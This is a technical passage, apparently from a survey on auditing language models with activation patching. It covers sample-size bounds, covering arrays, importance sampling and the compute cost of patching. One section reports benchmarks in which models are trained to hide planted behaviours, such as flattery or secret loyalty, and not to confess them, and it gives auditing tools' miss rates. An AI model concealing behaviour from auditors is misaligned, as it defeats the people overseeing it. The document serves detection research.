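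Böhme worked on a problem in software testing that resembles an auditor's. A company used a fuzzer, a program that generates test inputs automatically, to help certify medical devices. The certification scheme didn't specify how much testing was enough, so researchers decided from experience when to stop. Böhme proposed treating each kind of program behaviour as a species. If no test has exposed an error, any error would be a new species, so the estimated chance of seeing a new species is also an upper estimate of the chance of exposing an error. An auditor who is looking for one kind of component and hasn't found it can likewise use the 2% as an upper estimate.

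In one testing campaign that Böhme describes in *STADS* (2018), a simpler estimate of the chance that the next input would follow a new path through the program was about 2 in 100 million after 100 hours, or roughly one new path per 50 million more inputs. Patching studies can't run nearly that many inputs, so rare findings remain a larger concern for them.

Böhme defends these estimators against the old objection that software behaves discontinuously, so tests of some inputs don't justify conclusions about others. He replies that the estimators don't assume continuity and that they performed well on real programs. He concedes that it is easy to write a program with a branch that almost never runs, but argues that typical programs aren't like this. That argument is weaker for a model with a deliberately hidden behaviour that only a secret phrase triggers. An auditor would need a targeted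 search to find that behaviour.

The estimate also requires independent draws. If all 28 contrasts that revealed H3 came from one template, H3 wouldn't count as a rare finding, even though the researcher would have missed it without that template. It would be better to count templates instead of contrasts. If five heads each appeared in only one of 10 templates, the next template should reveal about 5/10, or 0.5, new heads on average.

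### Sampling the rare types on purpose

A researcher who knows which contrast types exist can use stratified sampling, fixing how many contrasts to draw from each type. The next table compares two ways to divide 1,200 contrasts. Each limit is for a single component and holds separately at 95% confidence.

| Type's share of the family | Contrasts in proportion to the share | Limit for this type | Equal numbers of contrasts | Limit for this type |
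|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 840 | 0.36% | 300 | 1.0% |
| 20% | 240 | 1.2% | 300 | 1.0% |
| 9% | 108 | 2.7% | 300 | 1.0% |
| 1% | 12 | 22% | 300 | 1.0% |

An auditor learns little about the rarest type from proportional sampling. Using equal numbers of contrasts for each type solves this problem, but it raises the limit for the family as a whole from 0.25% to 0.70%, because the most common type gets fewer contrasts. An auditor who worries mainly about unusual prompts should still use equal numbers.

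Proportional stratification never gives a worse overall limit than simple random sampling. If type i makes up a share wᵢ of the contrasts and a fraction pᵢ of its contrasts are revealing, the probability of n null results under stratification is the product of (1 − pᵢ)^(n × wᵢ) over all types. Since the logarithm is concave, this product is at most (1 − p)^n, the probability under simple random sampling, where p is the average of the pᵢ weighted by wᵢ.

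### Covering combinations of attributes

Stratifying by one attribute at a time can still miss a component that responds to a combination, as B does. With 10 yes-or-no attributes, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, which may be too many to write and patch. A covering array is a much smaller selection of these that still includes, for any few attributes, every combination of their values.

Kacker, Lei and colleagues (2011) define a binary covering array of strength t as a table of 0s and 1s in which any t columns contain all 2^t possible sequences. For 10 attributes and strength 2, six settings are enough:

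| Setting | a | b | c | d | e | f | g | h | i | j |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Setting 1 gives every pair of attributes the values (0, 0). In the other five settings, each attribute is 1 three times, and no two attributes are 1 in the same three settings. Any two different groups of three settings out of five share at least one setting, which gives (1, 1). Each group also has a setting that the other lacks, which gives (1, 0) and (0, 1).

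Suppose N and T from the toy model are any two of these 10 attributes. At least one of the settings has N = T = 1, which switches B on. If B is off on the clean input, patching it from that setting has an effect of +3. Changing one attribute at a time from a clean input with N = T = 0 would never reveal B, even after all 10 changes. Six settings chosen by coin flips would miss B 18% of the time. Being 95% sure of covering every combination of every pair would take 29 such settings.

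For the toy model's original three attributes, the four settings (0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 1), (1, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 0) are enough. The third is the clean input, and the other three reveal A and B but not C1 or C2, which are redundant on that input. Using each setting in turn as the clean input and the others as corrupted inputs gives 12 contrasts, which reveal all four components.

Mueller and colleagues warn that naive sampling of corrupted inputs can leave out crucial settings. They wanted to distinguish activations that encode the position of the right option in a multiple-choice question from activations that encode its letter. If only the position changes, patching either kind leads to the same new answer. If only the letters change, the position activations stay the same, so patching them has no effect. If both change, patching either kind has an effect, and the two kinds lead to different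 answers.

Software engineers use covering arrays for the same reason. In *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, Kuhn, Lei and Kacker recommend going beyond pairs to detect failures that occur only when several parts interact. A component that needs attributes a, f and j all to be 1 would never switch on in the six settings above, because none of them contains that combination. In an example from LogiGear Magazine, 13 settings cover every combination of values for any three of 10 binary attributes.

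The number of settings required grows only logarithmically with the number of attributes, but steeply with the size of the combinations to be covered. With 20 attributes of five values each, one standard algorithm needs 444 settings to cover all combinations of three attributes and 3,019 to cover all combinations of four. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes tables of covering arrays, so researchers don't need to construct their own.

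Researchers can also measure how many combinations an existing dataset covers. As NIST's *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* points out, any set of tests covers at least some of them. For example, changing each of 10 attributes separately from 0 to 1 covers three of the four combinations for every pair, or 75%. The missing combination is (1, 1), which B needs.

A covering array guarantees coverage only of the attributes the researcher listed, and some combinations may be impossible to write as natural sentences. The array also isn't a random sample, so it doesn't support the 3/n bound. A researcher can get both coverage and the bound by taking the attributes from the array and drawing everything else, such as names and wording, at random many times for each setting. The bound then applies to each setting separately.

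### How many interventions identify a causal graph?

Theorems about causal discovery concern how many sets of variables a researcher has to intervene on, rather than how many contrasts are needed. In *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*, Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2012) considered N variables whose causal graph has no feedback loops. They assumed that the variables have no unmeasured common causes, the sample is unbiased, and every experiment reveals exactly which variables are statistically independent.

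If each experiment randomises only one variable, N − 1 experiments are enough to find the whole graph of N variables, and in the worst case all of them are necessary. If each experiment can randomise any number of variables independently, the number falls to log₂(N) + 1, with the logarithm rounded down. For the 156 heads and MLP layers of GPT-2 small, it would take eight experiments instead of 155.

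Fewer experiments are needed because each one can test many pairs of variables at once. An experiment that randomises X but not Y shows whether X influences Y. An experiment that randomises neither shows whether they are directly connected, but may not show the direction. One experiment of each kind is enough for any pair.

Eight variables can be numbered in binary from 000 to 111. The first experiment randomises the variables whose first digit is 1, the second those whose second digit is 1, and the third those whose third digit is 1. Any two variables differ in at least one digit, so at least one experiment randomises only one of them. The fourth and last experiment randomises nothing.

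When an experiment can randomise at most k variables, with k below N/2, Eberhardt and colleagues' bound is

(N/k − 1) + (N/2k) × log₂(k)

For 64 variables and at most eight at a time, this gives 7 + 4 × 3 = 19 experiments, compared with 63 for one at a time and seven without a limit.

These numbers can't be used as the number of contrasts needed, because each experiment in the theorem includes enough data to establish every independence with certainty, which could take thousands of contrasts. The theorem's assumptions also fail easily in a network. In the toy model, for example, C1 and C2 are correlated because both copy F, so F has to be one of the measured variables. However, a transformer's layers already fix the direction of every possible edge, so the experiments don't have to establish those directions.

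The theorem does support patching several components independently. If a researcher randomises C1 and C2 separately, y depends on C1 whenever C2 is 0 and on C2 whenever C1 is 0, so both redundant components show an effect.

### Calibration on planted mechanisms

All these calculations rely on assumptions about how contrasts and components behave. A researcher can test the whole procedure by planting mechanisms in models and counting how many it misses.

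For example, a researcher could plant mechanisms that 1% of the contrasts reveal and search for each with 299 contrasts. The basic bound predicts a miss rate of 5%. If the procedure misses 20% of the mechanisms, it performs as if it had used only ln(0.2)/ln(0.99), or about 160, independent contrasts. The figure of 160 reflects both imperfect detection and similarity among the contrasts.

The number of planted mechanisms limits the precision of such a test. A procedure that finds all 14 planted behaviours could still have a miss rate of up to 19%, by the same zero-finding bound. Testing several models with the same behaviour adds less information than testing different behaviours.

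#### Known circuits

For *MIB*, Mueller and colleagues trained a small transformer, with six layers of four heads each, to identify indirect objects through a circuit that they had specified. They then scored different methods by the probability that each ranks a randomly chosen edge from the circuit above a randomly chosen edge outside it.

| Method | Score on the known circuit |
|---|---|
| Best variant of EAP-IG | 0.81 |
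| EAP with mean activations | 0.78 |
| EAP with paired corrupted inputs | 0.73 |
| Random ranking | 0.44 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.28 |

Exact patching did worse than chance, although its circuits matched the model's behaviour best on GPT-2 small. Mueller and colleagues suggest that this happened because they used fewer examples for exact patching, which is slow, and because patching each edge separately may not predict the effect of changing several together. Since random rankings should average 0.5, the 0.44 suggests that small differences between methods mean little here. The result for exact patching is still a warning that a method can measure each effect correctly but fail to find the circuit.

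#### Hidden behaviours

Other benchmarks test whether an auditor can discover behaviours that a model was trained to hide. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country. They planted each behaviour in two ways and trained each resulting model not to confess by two separate methods, which gave 56 models. An AI agent investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools and could make 10 guesses per investigation.

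The agent identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone. The best additional tool, which used another model to generate varied texts for the target to complete, raised this to 58.0%, so even the best configuration missed the behaviour in 42% of runs. None of the tools was activation patching, so these figures don't give a miss rate for patching.

Detection rates also differed widely between behaviours, so the average does not show which kinds a tool tends to miss. The chat-only agent found a concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a tendency to defer to users in only 17. When the agent could also read conversations from Petri, an automated auditing program, it found the concern for animal welfare in 37 runs and the tendency to defer in 41.

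Sheshadri and colleagues also found that tools that produced useful evidence in separate tests often didn't help the agent. The agent might use a tool too rarely or fail to turn the evidence into a correct guess. Calibration should therefore test how the auditor interprets the results as well as the patching effects.

A failure to find a planted behaviour should also count as a miss only if the model actually shows that behaviour. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models against preregistered criteria. Each model had to show its planted behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and at a rate reliably more than 20 percentage points above that of an untrained model. Seven models passed. Including the other six in a calibration could make a good method look worse than it is.

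#### Why a measured miss rate may not carry over

How often a tool finds a planted behaviour depends on how developers planted it. In AuditBench, the best tool succeeded in more than 80% of runs on models trained on documents that described the behaviour. On models trained on example conversations, it outperformed ordinary chat by much less.

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested whether some behaviours are easier to find simply because they are stronger. They planted three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, in two models with about a billion parameters. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often.

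Activation oracles, which are models trained to describe another model's activations, identified the quirk 41.1% of the time on average when Szablewski and colleagues added it after the model's normal training. The average was 10.8% when they mixed the quirk into a normal stage of training, and 16.3% for new models trained on the outputs of models that already had the quirk. For equally frequent behaviour, the miss rate could therefore be anywhere from about 59% to 89%.

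The order of the training data made little difference, so chance variation in training probably doesn't explain these results. The ranking of training methods often changed with the quirk, the base model and the tool, so a correction factor from one set of models may be wrong for another.

Current benchmarks make detection look too easy if behaviours that arise in ordinary training resemble the ones that were mixed into normal training. But artificial training can also make detection look too hard. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) applied the logit lens, which converts a model's intermediate activations into token predictions, to 19 of the models from *The Model Organism Lottery*. The lens revealed the planted behaviour more clearly in models that had kept more of their general knowledge (correlation 0.76). A tool may therefore miss a planted behaviour partly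 because the training damaged the model.

*Would this change your answer?* (2026) calls it unclear whether a tool that helps with planted behaviours also helps with natural ones. Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing each method on models with several training histories and base architectures. An auditor could then use the highest miss rate among those models instead of the average, though a natural mechanism could still be harder to find than any planted one.

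## Can a search or a proof replace a larger sample of contrasts?

Suppose a component has a large effect on one contrast in a million and none on the others. A researcher who draws 1,000 contrasts at random has a 0.1% chance of seeing the effect, and would need about three million to raise that chance to 95%. Instead of enlarging the sample, the researcher could search for the contrasts that matter, estimate the probability of the rare effect indirectly, or prove that a region of inputs contains no such effect.

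### Searching for the worst contrasts

Most evaluations report how well a circuit matches the full model on average. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) instead looks for the contrasts on which a circuit's output differs most from the full model's. It tests three published circuits. Two are the circuits for indirect object identification and year completion in GPT-2 small. The third, in a four-layer model without MLPs, predicts which parameter a Python function's docstring will describe next.

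For each contrast, they ran the full model on the clean input, ran the circuit with everything outside it patched from the corrupted input, and computed the KL divergence between the two outputs:

KL = sum over all tokens t of M(t) × ln(M(t) / C(t))

M(t) and C(t) are the probabilities that the full model and the circuit give to token t. The divergence is 0 if the outputs are identical. If the full model gives one token a probability close to 1, a divergence of 7 means that the circuit gives that token a probability of about 0.1%.

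They tested a million contrasts per circuit in two ways. The matched contrasts followed the original work. In indirect object identification, for example, both sentences had the same place and object. The mixed contrasts paired each of 1,000 clean inputs with each of 1,000 corrupted inputs.

| Circuit | Mean, matched | 99th percentile, matched | Largest, matched | Mean, mixed | Largest, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
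| Indirect object identification | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 | 5.15 | 14.64 |
| Docstring | 1.38 | 4.57 | 9.97 | 3.91 | 12.07 |
| Year completion | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 2.09 | 5.31 |

For indirect object identification, the worst matched contrast was more than 15 standard deviations above the mean. The sentences in the worst contrasts look ordinary. In one, Stephen and Jacob have fun at a house, and Jacob gives a necklace to someone. The full model continues with "Stephen", but the circuit continues with "Jacob".

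uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suspected that parts of the model outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. In the ten worst mixed contrasts, six of the clean sentences involve a kiss or a necklace, but the other four involve a basketball, so romance can't be the whole explanation. For the docstring circuit, seven of the ten worst contrasts shared one corrupted input. It had a parameter called "file", which the circuit often predicted although the clean input didn't contain it. The year-completion circuit had no comparable failures. Even on its ten worst mixed contrasts, its top answer was the same as the model's.

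Unlike an average, these examples give a researcher something specific to investigate. But they are the worst of a random sample rather than the result of an optimised search. If one clean input in a million triggers a mechanism, a random sample of 1,000 clean inputs has a 0.1% chance of including such an input, however many corrupted inputs the researcher combines them with.

uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso also derived how many independent contrasts are needed to bound a percentile of the divergence. With 59, the largest observed value is at least as high as the true 95th percentile with 95% confidence, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 5%. This is the random-sampling bound in another form, so reaching the worst millionth still takes three million contrasts.

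An optimiser could go further by changing the inputs step by step to increase the divergence, but its failure would be hard to interpret. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that an optimiser can miss a behaviour by varying the wrong kind of input or by getting stuck at a local optimum. It can also find cases too rare to matter in practice. If only an exact five-token phrase triggers a mechanism, and the first four correct tokens have no effect, an optimiser that changes one token at a time gets no sign of progress.

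### Small denominators

A search returns the contrasts that score worst on the chosen measure, including any where the measure itself is unreliable. Faithfulness is unreliable when its denominator, the full model's change in output, is close to zero. Wu and colleagues used this to explain the wide variation between examples that *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* had reported.

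Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for every example to test whether the scores varied because a circuit chosen for its average score suits some examples better than others. The scores still varied widely. Wu and colleagues consider the variation largely benign, because it reflects the division by a small number more than the quality of the circuits.

They also found that edge scores are spread more evenly when the output changes less. Suppose three edges contribute 8, 1 and 1 to the output change on one example, and 2, 1 and 1 on another. A circuit with only the first edge misses 2 on both, which is 20% of the change on the first example and 50% on the second.

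This argument doesn't explain the failures on indirect object identification, because KL divergence has no such denominator and the circuit there predicted a different name. But an auditor looking for the worst contrasts should rank them by KL divergence or the raw gap, because ranking them by faithfulness would mostly find contrasts with near-zero denominators.

### Importance sampling

A successful search can also lead to a probability. In importance sampling, the researcher draws inputs from a distribution q that favours the rare event, then weights each one to correct for how often it occurs under the real distribution p:

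P(event) = E[p(x)/q(x) if the event occurs on x, otherwise 0], with x drawn from q

Suppose a component has an effect only when 20 independent attributes, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, are all 1. This happens on one input in 2²⁰, or about a million. If q instead sets each attribute to 1 with a probability of 90%, the component has an effect in about 122 of 1,000 draws. Each of these draws gets a weight of (0.5/0.9)²⁰, or 7.8 in a million, to correct for the oversampling. Multiplying 122 by this weight and dividing by 1,000 gives an estimated frequency of about one in a million, with a standard error of 8.5% of that value. Sampling from the original distribution would take about 145 million inputs to reach the same precision.

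The result depends on choosing q well. If q wrongly favours 0 for ten of the attributes, the right combination comes up about once in 29 billion draws. The formula is still unbiased, but in practice the estimate will be zero.

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested importance sampling on transformers with one, two and four layers. They estimated how often a particular token would have the highest logit on random inputs, such as strings of English words or Python tokens. The true probabilities were between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They measured these with 4.3 billion runs per model and type of input, but allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs.

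The search used gradients to find input tokens that raise the target's logit. Adjusting each position independently worked better in the smaller models, but exploring combinations of tokens worked better in the larger ones, probably because interactions between tokens matter more there.

Importance sampling requires a formula for p(x), the probability of input x. Wu and Hilton had one because they drew every token independently, but the tokens in prompts people write depend on one another. They suggest using the output of a separate generative model as the input distribution instead. In a patching study, x would be a contrast and the event would be an effect above the detection threshold, so the researcher would need to know the probability of each contrast in the family.

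Any method of finding bad inputs can supply q if the researcher can compute the weights. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) describes related work by Angell and colleagues, who altered a model's activations to make harmful answers to a fixed prompt more common. They then weighted the answers to estimate how often the unaltered model would give harmful ones, using far fewer samples than random sampling needs.

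Importance sampling still fails whenever the search can't find inputs that produce the target output. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic hash function. Finding an input with a particular hash is computationally infeasible, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the output as random.

### Extrapolating from ordinary inputs

Wu and Hilton therefore also tried methods that don't require observing the event. Their best one splits the model's final activations into two uncorrelated parts, a and b, and combines every observed a with every observed b. This gives up to 4.3 billion artificial activations from 65,536 inputs. The estimated probability is the share of these that would make the target token the model's top prediction.

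The method assumes that a and b are independent, but parts can be uncorrelated without being independent. Suppose a is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and b is 1 when a is 0 and otherwise 0. They are uncorrelated and never both 1 on a real input, but after recombination they are both 1 in one ninth of cases.

Importance sampling was more accurate than recombination in Wu and Hilton's comparison. However, they first adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities, partly because their measure of error is undefined for an estimate of zero. Parulekar and Liu object that someone who needs the estimate wouldn't have the true probabilities. They found that, without this adjustment, importance sampling often gave zero for the rarest tokens, while recombination gave estimates that were too high, especially for those tokens.

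Parulekar and Liu propose splitting the rare event into more common steps. They start with many activations, discard those furthest from producing the target token, replace them with slightly changed copies of the others, and repeat until the activations produce it. If each step keeps half the activations, 20 steps correspond to a probability of about one in a million.

On the same small models, this procedure was less biased than recombination, but its errors varied more from token to token. Some estimates were far too low because the distribution Parulekar and Liu fitted to the activations had the wrong tails. The procedure can also reach activations that no text produces. If underestimates do much more harm than overestimates, recombination is the better choice because it tends to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu treat their estimates as diagnostic evidence, not as certified bounds.

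Jones and colleagues extrapolated in larger models, from small tests to much larger deployments. They estimated the probability P that each query elicits a given behaviour, such as instructions for making a dangerous chemical, and converted it into a score:

score = −ln(−ln P)

Extreme value theory, which describes the largest values in a sample, suggests that the highest scores often rise by a constant amount each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Jones and colleagues fitted a straight line to the ten highest scores in a test and extended it to larger numbers of queries. In the table below, the first two rows are hypothetical test results and the other three are calculated from the line.

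| Number of queries | Score of the worst query | Probability of the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.0 | 0.06% |
| 1,000 | −1.5 | 1.1% |
| 10,000 | −1.0 | 6.6% |
| 100,000 | −0.5 | 19% |
| 1,000,000 | 0 | 37% |

The forecasts used 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000, mainly on Anthropic models from 2024. They were within a factor of 10 of the true value 72% of the time, although the average error was a factor of about 50. They were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a normal distribution to all the scores.

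Jones and colleagues assume that the test queries come from the same distribution as deployment queries, and that the test is large enough to show the shape of the tail. The second assumption is harder for an auditor to accept. A researcher could extrapolate the largest patching effects in the same way, but component B in the toy model has an effect of either 0 or 3. Suppose a component like B has an effect of 3 on one contrast in a million, and only incidental effects on the rest, with a standard deviation of 0.2. Extrapolating from the tail of 1,000 contrasts would give a forecast of roughly 1 for the largest effect among a million contrasts. Nothing in the sample would indicate that the true value is 3, because the rare effect isn't a more extreme version of the common ones.

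### Proofs over a region of inputs

A proof can cover infinitely many contrasts at once. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, used neural network verification, which proves properties of a network's output for every input in a region. One of their guarantees concerns corrupted inputs:

‖C(x, a) − M(x)‖ ≤ δ for every a that an input in region Z can produce

M(x) is the full model's output on the clean input x. C(x, a) is the circuit's output when everything outside the circuit has the activations a, and δ is the permitted difference between the two outputs. The guarantee is equivalent to testing every corrupted input in Z. Another guarantee fixes the replacement activations and covers every clean input in a region.

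For example, let the full model be y = 2a + max(0, b − 1), and let the circuit consist of a alone, with b patched. On the clean input, b is 0.5, so the last term is 0. The circuit is exact if b stays between 0 and 0.9 throughout the region, because the last term is then always 0. If b can reach 1.5, the circuit can be wrong by 0.5, and a random sample in which b stayed below 1 would miss this error.

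Hadad and colleagues verify such a property by joining the full network to a copy of the circuit and bounding the difference between their outputs. The answer can be exact if the network is piecewise linear. In practice, verifiers usually compute bounds that may be too wide. For instance, u − u is always 0, but if u lies between 0 and 1, bounding each term separately gives a range from −1 to 1. A failed proof therefore doesn't always mean that the circuit lacks the property.

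Hadad and colleagues tested image models commonly used in verification research. They report that even tiny changes to an image broke the faithfulness of circuits found by sampling. Their own circuits came with proofs of faithfulness across a region of inputs, such as all images within a small distance of a given one.

Text is harder to cover in this way because replacing "John" with "Mary" moves the input from one token's vector to another, whereas pixel values can change gradually. A small region around one token's vector may contain no other token. A region large enough to include many names would also contain a great many points that correspond to no text, so the verifier's bounds would probably be much wider.

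A proof of faithfulness also doesn't show that a circuit includes every relevant component. In one of Hadad and colleagues' examples, a network receives two binary inputs, x₁ and x₂, and outputs x₂. One component computes x₂ directly. A second computes x₁ and a third computes x₁ XOR x₂, which together also give x₂. These two circuits both match the full network on every input but have no components in common. An auditor who had proved one of them faithful would still not know about the other.

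### Proofs of average performance

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) uses an explanation of how a model works to prove a lower bound on its accuracy over a stated distribution. The model was a one-layer transformer without MLPs that had learned to output the largest of several numbers.

The simplest proof is to run the model on every input. This gives the exact accuracy, but with ten numbers from 0 to 63 there are 64¹⁰, or about 10¹⁸, inputs. An explanation of how the model works can make the proof much shorter. Suppose the model selects the larger of two such numbers and copies it. A researcher might prove from the weights that it always gives the right answer when the numbers differ by at least 2. This covers 3,906 of the 4,096 possible pairs, so the accuracy is at least 3,906/4,096, or about 95.4%. The model may also be right on the other pairs,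 but the proof doesn't establish this.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) points out that researchers can use such proofs to assess explanations obtained by other methods. A more faithful explanation allows a higher guaranteed accuracy or a shorter proof. The original study found preliminary evidence for this on its small model.

The main obstacle to compact proofs was the accumulation of small errors that the explanation didn't account for. A proof has to allow for all of them being as harmful as possible at once. Ten errors of size 0.2 could add up to 2, but if their signs were random and independent, they would typically add up to about 0.6. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* therefore suggests replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates for the typical case. Parulekar and Liu describe a 2026 method by Wilson Wu, Victor Lecomte and colleagues that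 makes such estimates for wide, randomly initialised MLPs and can be more efficient than sampling. They contrast these networks with trained transformers, which are harder to analyse mathematically.

Even a successful accuracy proof may provide little information about rare mechanisms. If the proof guarantees 95.4% accuracy, the model could do anything on the other 4.6% of inputs. To rule out errors on one input in a million, the bound would have to exceed 99.9999%. Even that bound would rule out only mechanisms that make the answer wrong, and a rarely used component can produce the right answer in a different way.

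### What an auditor can conclude from each method

These methods support different conclusions when an auditor finds no sign of a missed mechanism.

| Method | Conclusion | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample of n contrasts | p is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence | Independent draws from the contrast family |
| Search | No limit on p | None would turn the failure into a probability without knowing how often the search misses such mechanisms |
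| Importance sampling | An estimate of p, which may be a false zero | The chosen distribution produces the event often enough |
| Extrapolation | An estimate of p or of the largest effect | Rare cases continue the pattern of common ones |
| Verification of a circuit | The circuit stays within δ of the model throughout the region | The region contains the inputs of interest |
| Compact proof | Accuracy is above a stated minimum | The stated distribution matches actual use |

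A search is most useful when it finds a contrast where the component has an effect, because one such contrast refutes the claim that the component doesn't matter, regardless of the sample's results. The researcher can then define a new contrast type based on that example and sample from it separately to measure how often, and how strongly, the component matters there.

Proofs and random samples can also divide the work between them. If a proof rules out any effect above the threshold on a share v of the contrast family, the researcher needs to sample only from the rest:

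p ≤ (1 − v) × p_rest

where p_rest is the upper limit from that sample. Suppose the proof covers 90% of the family and 1,000 random contrasts from the other 10% show no effect. The limit on p is then 0.1 × 0.30%, or 0.03%, which would take about 10,000 contrasts without the proof. The proof would have to concern the component's patching effect itself, since a guarantee of high accuracy would not be enough.

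## What does patching over many contrasts cost in computation?

Exact patching runs the model again for every component and every contrast, so its compute grows with the number of components times the number of contrasts. With gradient approximations, compute barely depends on the number of components, and the approximation that needs the least compute can also reuse computation across contrasts. But that approximation assumes that the output responds linearly to each activation, so it can't distinguish resampling from mean ablation.

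### Exact patching

Méloux and colleagues estimate that patching takes two forward passes (ordinary runs of the model) per edge and contrast. For the 32,491 edges in Mahale's version of GPT-2 small and 1,000 contrasts, the total is about 65 million forward passes. Storing the activations from the clean and corrupted runs leaves only one new pass per edge and contrast, which halves the total to about 32.5 million.

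Patching smaller components takes more forward passes because there are more of them. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neurons in Chinchilla 70B for a single 1,024-token prompt, counting each neuron separately at each token position. Each would need its own forward pass for every contrast.

Mueller and colleagues patched edges exactly in GPT-2 small and in a Qwen-2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters, but exact patching took too long on larger models. The running time also limited them to a small number of examples, which may explain a poor result on indirect object identification in Qwen. There, the faithfulness of the circuits from exact patching differed from the ideal value of 1 by 0.49 on average across circuit sizes, compared with 0.15 for a gradient approximation and 0.72 for random circuits.

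### Edge attribution patching

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, introduced edge attribution patching (EAP), which estimates the effects of all edges from two forward passes and one backward pass. A backward pass starts at the output and computes gradients, which show how fast the output measure would change if each activation changed slightly. The score for an edge e is

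EAP score = (M_e(x') − M_e(x)) · g_e(x)

where M_e(x) and M_e(x') are the clean and corrupted activations and g_e(x) is the gradient in the clean run. The dot multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. This is a first-order approximation: it assumes that the output keeps changing at its initial rate all the way from the clean activation to the corrupted one. If the output is y = a² and patching changes a from 1 to 0, the gradient is 2 and the score is −2, although the actual effect is −1.

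All edges into a component share one gradient, because the component's input is their sum. The number of passes therefore doesn't depend on the number of edges, as *Beyond Patching* (2026) also points out. For 1,000 contrasts, EAP takes 2,000 forward and 1,000 backward passes. A backward pass usually takes about as much compute as two forward passes, so the total is equivalent to about 4,000 forward passes. Exact patching takes 32.5 million, roughly 8,000 times as many.

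EAP's scores for individual edges can be inaccurate. On the docstring task, Syed and colleagues found only a weak correlation between EAP scores and exact effects (R² = 0.27), and the scores were about twice as large as the effects. EAP still recovered published circuits better on average than ACDC, which uses exact patching.

EAP also fails completely with some output measures, such as the KL divergence between the patched and clean outputs. This divergence is at its minimum of 0 in the clean run, so every gradient, and therefore every score, is zero. The logit difference doesn't have this problem.

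### Sharing one gradient between many contrasts

The gradient g_e(x) does not depend on the corrupted input, so a researcher can compute it once for each clean input and reuse it. Suppose a study has 1,000 clean inputs with 20 corrupted inputs each. Treating the 20,000 contrasts separately would take 40,000 forward and 20,000 backward passes. Sharing gradients reduces this to 21,000 forward passes, one per input, and 1,000 backward passes, one per clean input.

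The saving is larger if clean inputs also share their corrupted inputs. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso made a million contrasts from 1,000 clean and 1,000 corrupted inputs. EAP would need only 2,000 forward and 1,000 backward passes for all of them, provided the token positions in the sentences match.

Corrupted inputs can share a clean input's backward pass only if the output measure stays the same when the corrupted input changes. Mueller and colleagues subtract the logit of the corrupted input's right answer from that of the clean input's right answer, so a clean input needs a separate backward pass for each distinct answer among its corrupted inputs. For denoising, the first-order formula instead uses the gradient in the corrupted run, so clean inputs with the same corrupted input can share a gradient, but different corrupted inputs can't.

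### What the shared gradient cannot distinguish

For a fixed clean input, the clean activation and the gradient are constants, so averaging the score over corrupted inputs affects only one term:

E[(M_e(x') − M_e(x)) · g_e(x)] = (E[M_e(x')] − M_e(x)) · g_e(x)

The right-hand side is the EAP score for patching in the mean activation. Running 20 corrupted inputs instead of one therefore only improves the estimate of that mean.

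In the earlier example of y = a², where a is +1 or −1, EAP loses the difference between resampling and mean ablation. With a = 1 on the clean input, resampling has an average effect of 0 and mean ablation has an effect of −1, but EAP gives −2 for both. Its scores for the two resampled values are 0 and −4, which average to −2, and its score for the mean activation is 2 × (0 − 1) = −2.

So a researcher who averages EAP scores over a broad contrast family to study resampling is actually estimating mean ablation. Mueller and colleagues' results suggest this can change the circuit considerably. On indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, the average gap between faithfulness and 1 was 0.03 when EAP used paired corrupted inputs and 0.29 when it used mean activations. But the comparison favours paired inputs, because the faithfulness test used the same kind of pairing.

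The identity holds only for signed averages, but Syed et al. and Kramár et al. average the absolute values of the scores. If the clean activation is 1, the gradient is 2 and the corrupted activations are −1 and 3, the scores are −4 and 4. Their mean absolute value is 4, whereas the mean corrupted activation of 1 gives a score of 0. Averaging absolute values therefore preserves some information about how much the activations vary, but none about how the output curves between the clean and corrupted activations, because each score is a linear approximation.

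### Integrated gradients

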